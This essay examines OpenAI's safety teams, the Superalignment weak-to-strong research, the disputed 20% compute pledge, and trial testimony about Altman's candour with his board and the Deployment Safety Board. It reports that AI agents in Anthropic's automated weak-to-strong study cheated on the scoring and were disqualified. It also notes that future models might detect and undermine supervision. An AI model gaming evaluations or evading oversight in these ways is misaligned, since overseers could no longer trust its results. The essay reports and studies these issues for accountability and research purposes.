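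Brundage did not say who had decided to dissolve the team or whether OpenAI had considered appointing a new leader, so it is unclear whether the team closed because he was leaving or he left knowing that it would close. heise online's *Artificial General Intelligence* noted that OpenAI gave no reasons for the dissolution. NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns* carried the company's statement to CNBC, which was entirely about Brundage. "We fully support Miles' decision to pursue his policy research outside industry," a spokesperson said, adding that the company looked forward to learning from his work.

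Brundage gave several reasons for leaving OpenAI and said he found it hard to rank them. He no longer had time for all the research he thought important, and some of it would have more impact from outside the industry. He wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, since people were right to question policy ideas from companies with a financial interest in them. He also thought he had done much of what he set out to do there.

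Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he struggled to publish on everything that mattered to him. Meyer reported this as OpenAI placing increasingly restrictive limits on what Brundage could say. Brundage's own account was milder. He thought it reasonable for companies to have some constraints and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, although he had not always agreed with the company's position. However, he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much".

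This is a drawback of doing policy research inside a company, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. A statement about regulation from a senior OpenAI employee can look like OpenAI's position, so lawyers and communications staff have good reason to read it closely. In the same post, Brundage argued against a race between democratic and autocratic countries, which he thought would encourage corner-cutting on safety and make an attack on Taiwan more likely. Obsolete contrasted this with Altman's view that democracies must prevail over China. Brundage thanked Altman, among others, for comments on a draft, so he could evidently voice this disagreement openly once he was leaving.

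Brundage's best-known statement was that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He also distinguished being ready in 2024 from being on track to be ready when AGI arrived. Being on track, he said, depended on regulation, companies' safety culture and how hard safety turned out to be. The quotation therefore does not show that he thought OpenAI was bound to fail, though he considered the remaining gaps large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

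Brundage was more positive than Campbell about the board. He called its recent additions "steps in the right direction" for safety and security culture, though he may have meant Kolter, who had joined two months before, and not the directors she doubted.

### Whether Brundage left in protest

Brundage called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work and did not describe his exit as a protest. He said he was glad to see the company continue to increase its investment in safety culture and processes, and he encouraged most people who had the chance to work there to do so, especially on safety and security. OpenAI offered funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones for his next project, and promised not to review the results before publication. He had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to.

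Obsolete was skeptical of this friendliness. Citing a comment on X, the newsletter suggested that if Brundage had finished advising OpenAI's executives, he may have concluded that they weren't listening. It also pointed out that a departing safety researcher who hopes the company can still improve has a reason not to scare off other safety-minded recruits. The timing looked suspicious too, as OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion and was planning to restructure. In 2019 Brundage had said that OpenAI's nonprofit status was partly why he was drawn to it, although he came to accept its for-profit arm.

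This reading is possible but hard to test, because almost any polite resignation letter would fit it. Brundage's post did not mention the restructuring. His message to colleagues is better evidence that he had concerns. He wrote, "We only have so much time to uplevel our culture and processes," and told staff they had an obligation to speak up, since OpenAI would not make the right decisions if they gave in to groupthink. He evidently thought OpenAI had to improve and still could. Musk's lawyers could fairly use the closure of his team as evidence, but his letter does little to support the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

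### Where the staff and the questions went

OpenAI formally kept everyone, but according to Campbell about half of the team left, including her. Adler also left in late 2024. His last work at OpenAI was on AGI readiness, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. He was blunter than Brundage when he announced his departure the following January. "An AGI race is a very risky gamble, with huge downside," he wrote in a post reported by Fortune (2025), and he said that no laboratory had a solution to alignment.

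Reassigning researchers can end a line of work even when nobody leaves. A researcher who joins a product policy team takes on that team's deadlines and can work on a paper about concentrations of power only in spare time. No manager is responsible for commissioning or funding the next paper, and nobody has the job of telling the board about problems it has not asked about.

Brundage's team had recently been developing a framework of "levels of AI", meant to replace the idea that AGI either exists or doesn't. He hoped that he and OpenAI would soon publish a paper on it. He did not say whether the framework was among the projects going to Achiam's team.

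There is still a good case for spreading the work across teams. A policy researcher who works alongside the engineers building a model may be able to change the model itself, whereas those engineers may never read an advisory team's memos, however good. For example, the agents paper left out methods for training safe agents because the techniques were changing too quickly, and it listed what training could do to reduce harm as an open question. OpenAI now has an Agent Safety team within its Safety Systems group that works on this. According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, the team turns real-world failures into training signals to prevent similar incidents.

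OpenAI has also advertised for a research team in Safety Systems that would study the risks of misaligned AGI "far in advance of when they can pose harm". Kolter testified that about 200 people at the company work on safety (Lopatto and Field, 2026). That is a serious effort, which makes it hard to argue that closing one policy team left OpenAI without people thinking about dangerous AI.

These examples are most convincing for questions about how models behave. Agent safety and dangerous capabilities fit well in a technical organization, where researchers can run tests and engineers can act on the results. Someone was also still clearly responsible for the economists' work, and a chief economist may have more influence than a sub-team of AGI Readiness did. The examples are much less convincing for concentration of power and for whether OpenAI as a whole is ready for what it is building. Moving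 closer to a product team does not help with either question, because both concern the company's strategy and its place in the world. OpenAI's executives and board decide those matters, and AGI Readiness advised them directly.

Brundage thought some policy research was better done outside companies, more often than safety and security work was. He accepted that he would lose access to some information but thought the public record was enough to justify urgency. He is now the founding executive director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*. He can publish without OpenAI's approval, but he no longer advises its board as part of his job. In 2024 he thought OpenAI still needed some people inside the company to push for good policy positions.

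## The Superalignment team: its research, its promised compute and its end

Superalignment needed chips, which AGI Readiness could largely do without. OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023 and pledged to devote a fifth of its existing compute to the problem the team would study. It closed the team in May 2024. Outsiders know more about this closure than about the end of AGI Readiness, because the team published its experiments and one of its two leaders said publicly why he had quit.

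### The problem and the plan

In 2023 developers aligned chatbots mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People pick the best of several answers that a model gives to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

This works only if people can tell which answer is better. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Reviewers could not reliably judge whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run. They would tend to approve code that looked right, so training would reward the model for making code look right. The developers might not notice, because the scores would keep rising.

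Leike and Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". They expected existing methods to fail for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which they thought could arrive within the decade. They focused on superintelligence rather than AGI because they were unsure how fast AI would improve and wanted to prepare for the harder case.

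Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the problem his main research focus. Leike was already head of alignment, and most of his previous team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). That earlier team is probably the alignment team Campbell remembered from when she started at OpenAI. When OpenAI closed Superalignment in May 2024, the team was ten months old but had absorbed most of the company's existing alignment researchers.

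The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of compute to work out how to align more capable systems. People would align a system roughly at their own level and use its help with the next, instead of having to supervise a superintelligence directly.

People would still have to trust the automated researcher. If it were misaligned, it could produce alignment research that looked sound but wasn't, and people would again be approving work they couldn't check. To address this, Leike and Sutskever proposed using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and studying how a model behaves on tasks that nobody supervised. They also wanted to automate the search for bad behavior and for warning signs inside the model, and to train some misaligned models on purpose to check that their methods caught them.

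They gave themselves four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems. They defined a solution as one that included evidence that would convince other machine learning researchers. They called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not promise to reach it. They noted that future models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training, which would defeat methods that depend on the model's cooperation.

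### The weak-to-strong experiment

In 2023 nobody had a model that surpassed people broadly enough to test whether people could supervise it, so the team looked for an analogy it could test immediately. That December, Burns and colleagues, including Sutskever and Leike, published an experiment in which a weak model stood in for the human supervisor and a strong model stood in for the superhuman AI.

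For each task, they trained three models:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. It made many mistakes. Its accuracy is the *weak performance*.
2. They trained a large model on those flawed labels. Its accuracy is the *weak-to-strong performance*.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling performance*.

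The large model may get right some examples that its teacher got wrong, even though it is trained to copy the teacher's labels, mistakes included. It has already learned a great deal from the text it read in its initial training. If it can already judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, the weak labels only have to indicate that this is the task.

The researchers measured this with the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

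PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) ÷ (strong ceiling performance − weak performance)

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model is right 90% of the time when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the small model's labels. The large model has then recovered 15 points of the 30-point gap, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR would be 0 if the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 if it did as well with the small model's labels as with correct answers.

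Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose initial training compute differed by a factor of up to about ten million. They tested the models on 22 standard language tasks, chess puzzles, and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. For the last task, they used the data OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

The students nearly always beat their teachers, but the margin varied widely. On the language tasks, students with even very weak teachers had a PGR above 20%, and the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess, the PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it fell to nearly zero with the smallest teachers. On the preference task, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

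The preference result is the most important of these because RLHF uses a reward model to represent human judgment during training. The method therefore worked worst on the task closest to how OpenAI aligned its products. Burns and colleagues similarly concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

They then tried simple improvements, such as rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess they used a chain of models, each training a slightly larger one, which helped because each step was small. The chain did little for the language tasks and nothing for the preference task. For the preference task, letting the student first read the conversations and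 candidate answers, without being told which ones people preferred, added roughly 10 to 20 points.

When the gap between the models in the experiment was large, a student often improved early in training and then got worse as it began to learn its teacher's mistakes. Surprisingly, larger students copied those mistakes less than smaller ones did.

That last finding is encouraging, but it may not hold when the teachers are people. Future models will have read huge amounts of human writing and will be very good at predicting what a person would say, errors included. The models in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting a smaller model, so Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their results might be too optimistic. They were also cautious because their students had probably seen questions like the test questions, with human answers, in their initial training. A superhuman model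 may have no such examples of superhuman work. To check whether this undermined their results, they used an old image classifier to teach a newer vision model that had never seen any labels in its initial training, and the student still did much better than its teacher.

They also measured only how accurately a reward model predicted preferences, and did not take the final step of RLHF, which is to train a chatbot against that model. Such training tends to push a chatbot toward answers the reward model overrates, so a reward model that is fairly accurate on ordinary answers can still be a poor guide.

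The weaker model supplied labels to a stronger one that was never trying to evade it, so Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, is too generous in describing the team as having successfully gotten a weaker model to control a stronger one. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them. Their main achievement was to take a question that people had mostly argued about in theory and make it one that a researcher could work on in an afternoon and get a numerical result.

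### What later research found

Other researchers supplied some of the theory that the 2023 experiment lacked. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors and traces them to the quality of the teacher and the way the student trains. A good teacher has to be both accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how likely it is to be right. Too much training on the weak labels hurts the student, as Burns and colleagues had seen. For tasks that involve predicting a quantity, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

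Anthropic published a follow-up, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in April 2026. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, also worked on this one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared its findings with the others. For comparison, two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

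Some of the agents' ideas were simple. One, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them. The best method also worked on tasks the agents had not developed it for. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives its PGR as 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding.

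These numbers cannot be compared with those from 2023, because Wen and colleagues used much smaller models and different data. When they tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also cheated. In the mathematics task, one ignored the teacher and told the student to pick the most common answer to each problem, which was usually correct. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

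Another difficulty is that the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and have them scored against the correct answers, which nobody will have for a task that only a superhuman model can do. The results on mathematics and coding make it unlikely that the agents had merely fitted their methods to one test, but they still could not make progress without someone who knew the right answers. Anthropic has since extended the approach by having Claude train models on its own to reduce failures such as deception and flattery, as measured by public benchmarks.

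This looks a lot like the automated alignment researcher that Leike and Sutskever proposed in 2023, at least for problems with a clear score, and it arrived before their deadline. The work continued after OpenAI closed the team, which is good for the world but a weak response to Campbell, because one of the team's former leaders was continuing it at a competitor.

### What OpenAI pledged

In the July 2023 announcement, OpenAI promised that over four years it would put 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" toward working out how to align superintelligence. Most people remember this as a promise to give the Superalignment team 20% of OpenAI's compute. The actual wording is narrower, since it covers only compute secured by the time of the announcement, and it is vaguer in several other respects.

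"Secured to date" fixes the amount as of July 2023. OpenAI was buying chips quickly, and the pledge did not cover any that it acquired later. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and that its capacity tripled every year after that. The pledge could mean that alignment research would have 20 units to use in each of the four years, or 20 units in total, an average of 5 a year.

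| Year | OpenAI's total capacity (hypothetical) | Share if alignment gets 20 units every year | Share if alignment gets 5 units every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Third | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Even on the generous reading, the alignment researchers' share of OpenAI's compute would fall from a fifth to less than a hundredth by the fourth year. They would have no fewer chips than before, but the models they had to study would have grown with the rest of the company.

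The pledge also set no schedule. A source told Kahn that nobody ever explained to the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The last option would have been by far the cheapest for OpenAI. In the hypothetical case, OpenAI could give the team 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth, when that would be only 0.6% of its capacity. OpenAI would have met its pledge, but the researchers would have waited three years for most of the compute.

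Nobody could prove in May 2024 that OpenAI had broken the literal promise, because more than three of the four years remained. But the team had four years to solve the problem, and compute that arrived at the end of that period would be of little use for research that has to start with small experiments and build on them.

OpenAI also left unclear who was supposed to get the compute. At the top of the announcement, it said it was starting a new team and dedicating the compute "to this effort", which most readers would take to mean the team. Further down, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute, so alignment work elsewhere in the company could fairly count toward the pledge. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", AIwire reported.

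### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received far less through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects. Kahn's sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, usually told the team, and others, including Murati, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

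All six spoke anonymously, some because they feared for their jobs and others because they feared for their equity. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticized it. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing its paperwork. Because the six are unnamed, readers can't tell how many of them worked on the team or saw the compute budget themselves. None of them gave Kahn a figure for the compute the team received.

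Leike wrote under his own name that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the previous few months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". "Sometimes" suggests a recurring problem, which is milder than the standing refusal Kahn's sources described. Still, Leike had run the team and had no obvious reason to invent a shortage, and OpenAI did not deny it. McGrew, Murati and the company did not answer Kahn's questions.

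One source said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Five others said that the trouble got worse after the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever took part. Sutskever never returned to work after the crisis, and Kahn's sources denied reports that he was still leading the team remotely. Leike therefore led it without him for about six months. The sources said Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence inside OpenAI to argue successfully for the team's compute.

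This weakens a common argument for dedicated safety teams. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted that Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across the company, and that critics prefer a dedicated team because it can secure resources and a place in decisions. Superalignment was a dedicated team with a famous leader and a published compute commitment, but it still could not get the chips, because the quarterly budget mattered more than how the company organized its safety staff.

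In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources "to research on AI safety". OpenAI had not previously answered this question. According to NDTV, it replied that it would continue to uphold the promise. On 1 August 2024 Altman posted that the company was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what it had said in July 2023.

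Altman's post differed somewhat from OpenAI's original pledge. He was right that the pledge did not reserve the compute for a single team, but it was for superintelligence alignment. "Safety efforts" is a much broader category that could include testing ChatGPT for harmful answers. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI had said the new team's work would be in addition to its work on the safety of current models. If ordinary product safety counts toward the 20%, OpenAI could meet the target without any new long-term research. Altman also left out the phrase "secured to date", which made the commitment sound larger than it was.

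The senators had made it easier for him to answer with a general assurance by describing the pledge as one about AI safety as a whole, although they cited the original announcement in a footnote. He would have found it harder to do so if they had asked how much compute had gone to superintelligence alignment since July 2023.

### May 2024

Several safety researchers had already left by the spring of 2024. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) lists William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking information. Aschenbrenner was a main author of the weak-to-strong paper.

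On Tuesday 14 May, in the week that OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. Within hours Leike posted just two words, "I resigned." Sutskever's statement called the company's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. He praised Altman, Brockman and Murati, and said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. He may have been tactful, but his statement was not a protest, and nothing he published that week supports the charge that OpenAI had neglected safety.

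Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts on X on Friday 17 May. In a passage quoted by BTW Media, he wrote that he and OpenAI's leaders had long disagreed about what the company should put first, and that the dispute had come to "a breaking point". He thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into security, safety and alignment. In his best-known sentence, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

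Leike explicitly blamed products, which Campbell's farewell message did not, and he had led Superalignment himself, so Musk's lawyers could have made the point about commercial pressure more directly with his posts than with her recollections. Leike was also more hopeful than his famous sentence suggests. Goldman (2024) reported that he ended by telling OpenAI's employees to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing" and said he believed they could make the necessary cultural change. Campbell made a similar appeal when she left half a year later.

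The same day, news broke that OpenAI had dissolved the team. The company told reporters that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research and, according to Axios, that this had begun "weeks ago". Kahn reported that OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members about the closure after Leike had resigned. If both accounts are accurate, OpenAI started to break up the team while Leike still led it, and told most of its members only after he had left. His departure then can't have been the original reason for the closure, and may have been partly a result of it. However, OpenAI had an interest in describing the change as a plan already under way, because otherwise it would appear that its main long-term safety project had collapsed in a week.

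Altman first agreed with Leike that "we have a lot more to do" and promised a longer post. Brockman published it on Saturday morning and signed it for both of them. They thanked Leike and said OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. They called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step", along with excellent security and "harmony of safety and capabilities".

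Kahn took them to mean that OpenAI would concentrate on testing the models it was developing and give less weight to theoretical approaches to future ones. There is a reasonable case for that, since developers learn a lot from how people use and misuse real systems, and methods designed for an imagined superintelligence may not suit a real one. But "theoretical" is a poor description of Superalignment, whose best-known result was an experiment on OpenAI's own models. Unlike product testers, the team was preparing for models whose answers nobody could judge.

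Altman and Brockman answered Leike's specific complaint about resources with a general account of their approach to safety. They did not dispute the shortage of compute and made no new commitment on it. They also did not disclose the amount the team had received, which would have settled the matter.

OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining staff within the company and continued alignment research. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo (2024), which cited Wired. He was a serious choice, since he had done as much as anyone to develop the reinforcement learning behind ChatGPT. But he left for Anthropic that August, according to Obsolete. By the end of that month, a former researcher had told Fortune that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024).

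## Review before release and the board's oversight

When Altman and Brockman answered Leike in May 2024, they stressed rigorous testing and said OpenAI would delay a release over safety concerns. By then OpenAI and Microsoft had been jointly reviewing the most capable models for about three years through the Deployment Safety Board. Musk's lawyers presented testimony that Altman had wrongly told a colleague that a model could skip this review, and that he had kept OpenAI's directors poorly informed.

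### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board was separate from the nonprofit's board of directors, and its members came from OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft described its review process in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The two companies set up the process in 2021, before any law required one, and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold needed a review before its first release, or before one of the companies deployed it in something else.

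Staff at both companies prepared detailed documents for each review, recording how they had looked for risks, measured them and tried to reduce them. Where appropriate, the documents included adversarial testing and third-party evaluations. The review also covered what the model could do, since its developers might not know.

Microsoft then ran its own review of any product that used the model. A model and a product can fail in different ways. Bing Chat, the search chatbot that Microsoft built partly on GPT-4, tended to respond badly in long conversations, so Microsoft capped the number of exchanges in a session. A review of GPT-4 alone could not have shown whether that cap worked.

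Microsoft did not name the joint board's members. It described a review and the papers that went into it but mentioned no vote or veto, so it is unclear whether the joint board could stop a release or only advise against one. Microsoft also didn't explain how OpenAI's nonprofit directors would find out what a review had concluded, or that one had not taken place. In practice, they depended on OpenAI's managers to tell them. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that OpenAI's structure worked only if its leaders kept the nonprofit's board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra.

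The thresholds also left room for disagreement. A reasonable person could say that a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 doesn't need another review if the board has already reviewed GPT-4. But an executive with a launch date to meet is a poor choice to make that decision.

### The test in India

Press accounts of the trial and of Altman's dismissal sometimes treat two incidents involving this board as one. In the earlier incident, Microsoft allegedly tested a version of GPT-4 on users in India before the board had reviewed it. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023.

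Microsoft certainly tested a chatbot in India. In February 2023, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dated a public test of Bing Chat to November 2022 and noted that users had already complained about it. Fortune (2023) also reported that people in India had apparently encountered the chatbot months before it told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it was in love with him. But the test does not prove that the chatbot ran on GPT-4 or that nobody had reviewed the model.

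Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models", and had used what it learned in the new Bing. This doesn't rule out a later test of GPT-4, which did not exist in 2020, because a test that began with older models could have switched to a newer one two years later. Microsoft was also answering questions about a badly behaved chatbot, not about a missed review. In its account for the UK summit, Microsoft said it had tested Bing Chat with OpenAI before a limited preview and then released it in stages. That description does not mention India.

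Altman is accused of not telling the directors. In a later article about his dismissal, Windows Central reported that he was "in attendance", apparently at a board meeting, but did not share the information. If that is right, Microsoft broke the review process and Altman concealed it, or at least failed to mention it. Windows Central also reported that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, but that detail may belong to the other incident, in which OpenAI's top lawyer contradicted Altman.

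During the trial, Microsoft's lawyers mostly tried to distance their client from the events in dispute. In the live updates by Robertson and colleagues, Lopatto joked that whenever one of them questioned a witness, the question was "And Microsoft wasn't there?" Microsoft's absence is a good answer to claims about what OpenAI's founders promised Musk in 2015, but it doesn't answer a complaint about a test that Microsoft ran.

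### Altman's statement about GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle longer documents, on 6 November 2023. The evidence about this model is much better because it comes from the sworn testimony of Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer when the model was announced. Jurors watched her recorded deposition on 6 May 2026, the day before Campbell appeared.

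Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Peters does not name the model, but Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo.

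After speaking to Altman, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found the two men were telling her different things. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

If Murati, the best-placed witness, is right, GPT-4 Turbo did get its review. But Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked David Schizer, the expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released it without one. Anyone who followed only that exchange would have thought OpenAI had skipped the review.

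The conversation must have happened before Altman's dismissal on 17 November 2023, because Ilya Sutskever had told the directors about the dispute by then. His 52-page memo to them included screenshots concerning Altman, Kwon and the review of GPT-4 Turbo. Molo questioned him on 1 October 2025 about screenshots in the memo, as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records. Sutskever had received the GPT-4 Turbo screenshots from Murati and had not spoken to Kwon himself. He testified that secondhand knowledge can be very useful but calls for further investigation.

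The screenshots are valuable because they date from the time of the events and don't depend on anyone's memory in 2026. But Murati supplied them, so they don't independently corroborate her account.

Peters wrote that Altman had lied to Murati, which goes a little further than her answer. Altman might have passed on false information by mistake, because he misunderstood Kwon or took an offhand remark as a formal opinion. Murati called the difference between their accounts "misalignment", which would fit either a lie or a mistake. But she plainly did not regard Altman as generally reliable. Asked whether he had been candid with her by the fall of 2023, she answered "Not always", according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used her testimony,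 along with Sutskever's and Toner's, to attack Altman's credibility when they cross-examined him. When The Verge had earlier asked Altman why the board lost trust in him, he said that would be "a better question for them".

Piedmont Exedra's summary of Campbell's testimony mentions neither incident, but it condenses her whole appearance into eight short paragraphs, so she may well have discussed one or both. She would have been a reasonable person to ask, because she was at OpenAI during both and had joined in 2021, the year the joint board began, to set up product safety processes.

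### Whether a missed review matters when nothing goes wrong

Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4 Turbo turned out to be catastrophically dangerous. Schizer testified that this would not excuse skipping a review, and there are good reasons to agree with him.

Suppose that one new model in twenty has a serious flaw that only a review would catch. If a company skips one review, there is a 95% chance that the model has no such flaw. If it skips twenty, the chance that it releases at least one seriously flawed model is about 64%. A single skipped review will therefore probably do no harm, even if skipping reviews is a dangerous habit. The company also can't review only the risky models, because it needs the review to find out which ones those are.

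People also learn from exceptions how seriously to take a rule. If the chief executive can exempt a model by saying that the lawyers agreed, the manager of the next product will want the same treatment. By the time the company has a model that could do great harm, its staff may have stopped treating the review as compulsory. The habit is much easier to build early, when mistakes do little harm.

OpenAI's defenders can reply that the process was new, and that one miss is weak evidence that the company's priorities had changed. The Deployment Safety Board was about a year old in November 2022. Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman and had no reason to flatter his company, testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She also called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry", meaning that nobody had a settled way to test whether a model was safe.

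To show that OpenAI had come to care less about reviewing its models, Musk would have needed an earlier period when it reviewed them better, and there wasn't an obvious one. The joint board did not exist when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. Microsoft allegedly bypassed a later joint review, and after that OpenAI's chief technology officer insisted on one that the chief executive said was unnecessary. This looks more like a company slowly learning to follow a procedure than one coming to care less about it.

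I find this reply persuasive about testing, but it does nothing for Altman's candor.

The tests were immature, but that does not explain why a chief executive would misstate legal advice or leave his directors unaware of a breach. Neither incident has much bearing on Campbell's main complaint, which was about long-term research rather than release reviews.

### What the directors knew

The directors' best-documented complaint is about OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company.

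Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, told the jury much the same. She said the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" that the release happened without any communication with them, and that this was the first concern about Altman she raised internally. A juror might discount her word because she now works for Musk's company Neuralink, but on this point she agrees with Toner, who has no such ties.

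Toner said the directors often learned of big developments from Twitter and not from Altman, according to Big Technology. Not consulting the board about ChatGPT would be defensible if it were the only example. OpenAI launched it as a free research preview, and a chief executive does not normally consult the board about every new product. The launch now looks like the most important event in the company's history, but it may have seemed minor beforehand.

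McCauley's testimony, which the jury heard immediately after Campbell's, was broader. When she joined the board in November 2018, she was "cautiously optimistic" about a structure she believed could resist pressure from investors. By 2023, she said, she and her colleagues had "buckets of concerns" about Altman: lying, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior managers. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also described "repeated crisis events" stemming from his behavior and a toxic culture in which others copied his dishonesty.

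McCauley and Toner both had a reason to make Altman's conduct sound serious, since they lost their seats because they voted to dismiss him. But their complaint matters for the lawsuit even if they exaggerated it. The nonprofit could control the business only if its directors could notice when the business strayed from the mission. Whatever their formal powers, they could not do that if they had to learn about releases from Twitter. McCauley testified that doubts were growing about whether the board exercised meaningful oversight of the for-profit arm, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

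### November 2023

Toner said the dismissal began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material came from Murati. Toner testified that what Sutskever and Murati reported added significantly to the directors' existing worries.

On 16 November, directors Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). The next day the board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave the public no examples.

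McCauley soon heard reports that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Over the weekend the directors negotiated about Altman's return while they looked for someone else to run the company. On Sunday they said they stood by their decision, and they chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. At about 2:30 on Monday morning Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

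More than 750 employees then signed the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board gave in. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed as well. Campbell signed because she feared where the staff would end up. Altman returned within days.

The directors could not persuade the staff to accept the dismissal. Toner put much of the blame on Murati, whom she called "remarkably passive". By Toner's account, Murati would stay on as interim chief executive only if the board made its decision look legitimate, and did not see that she could do this herself by telling her team what she had told the directors. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see how events would turn out, without realizing that she could determine the outcome.

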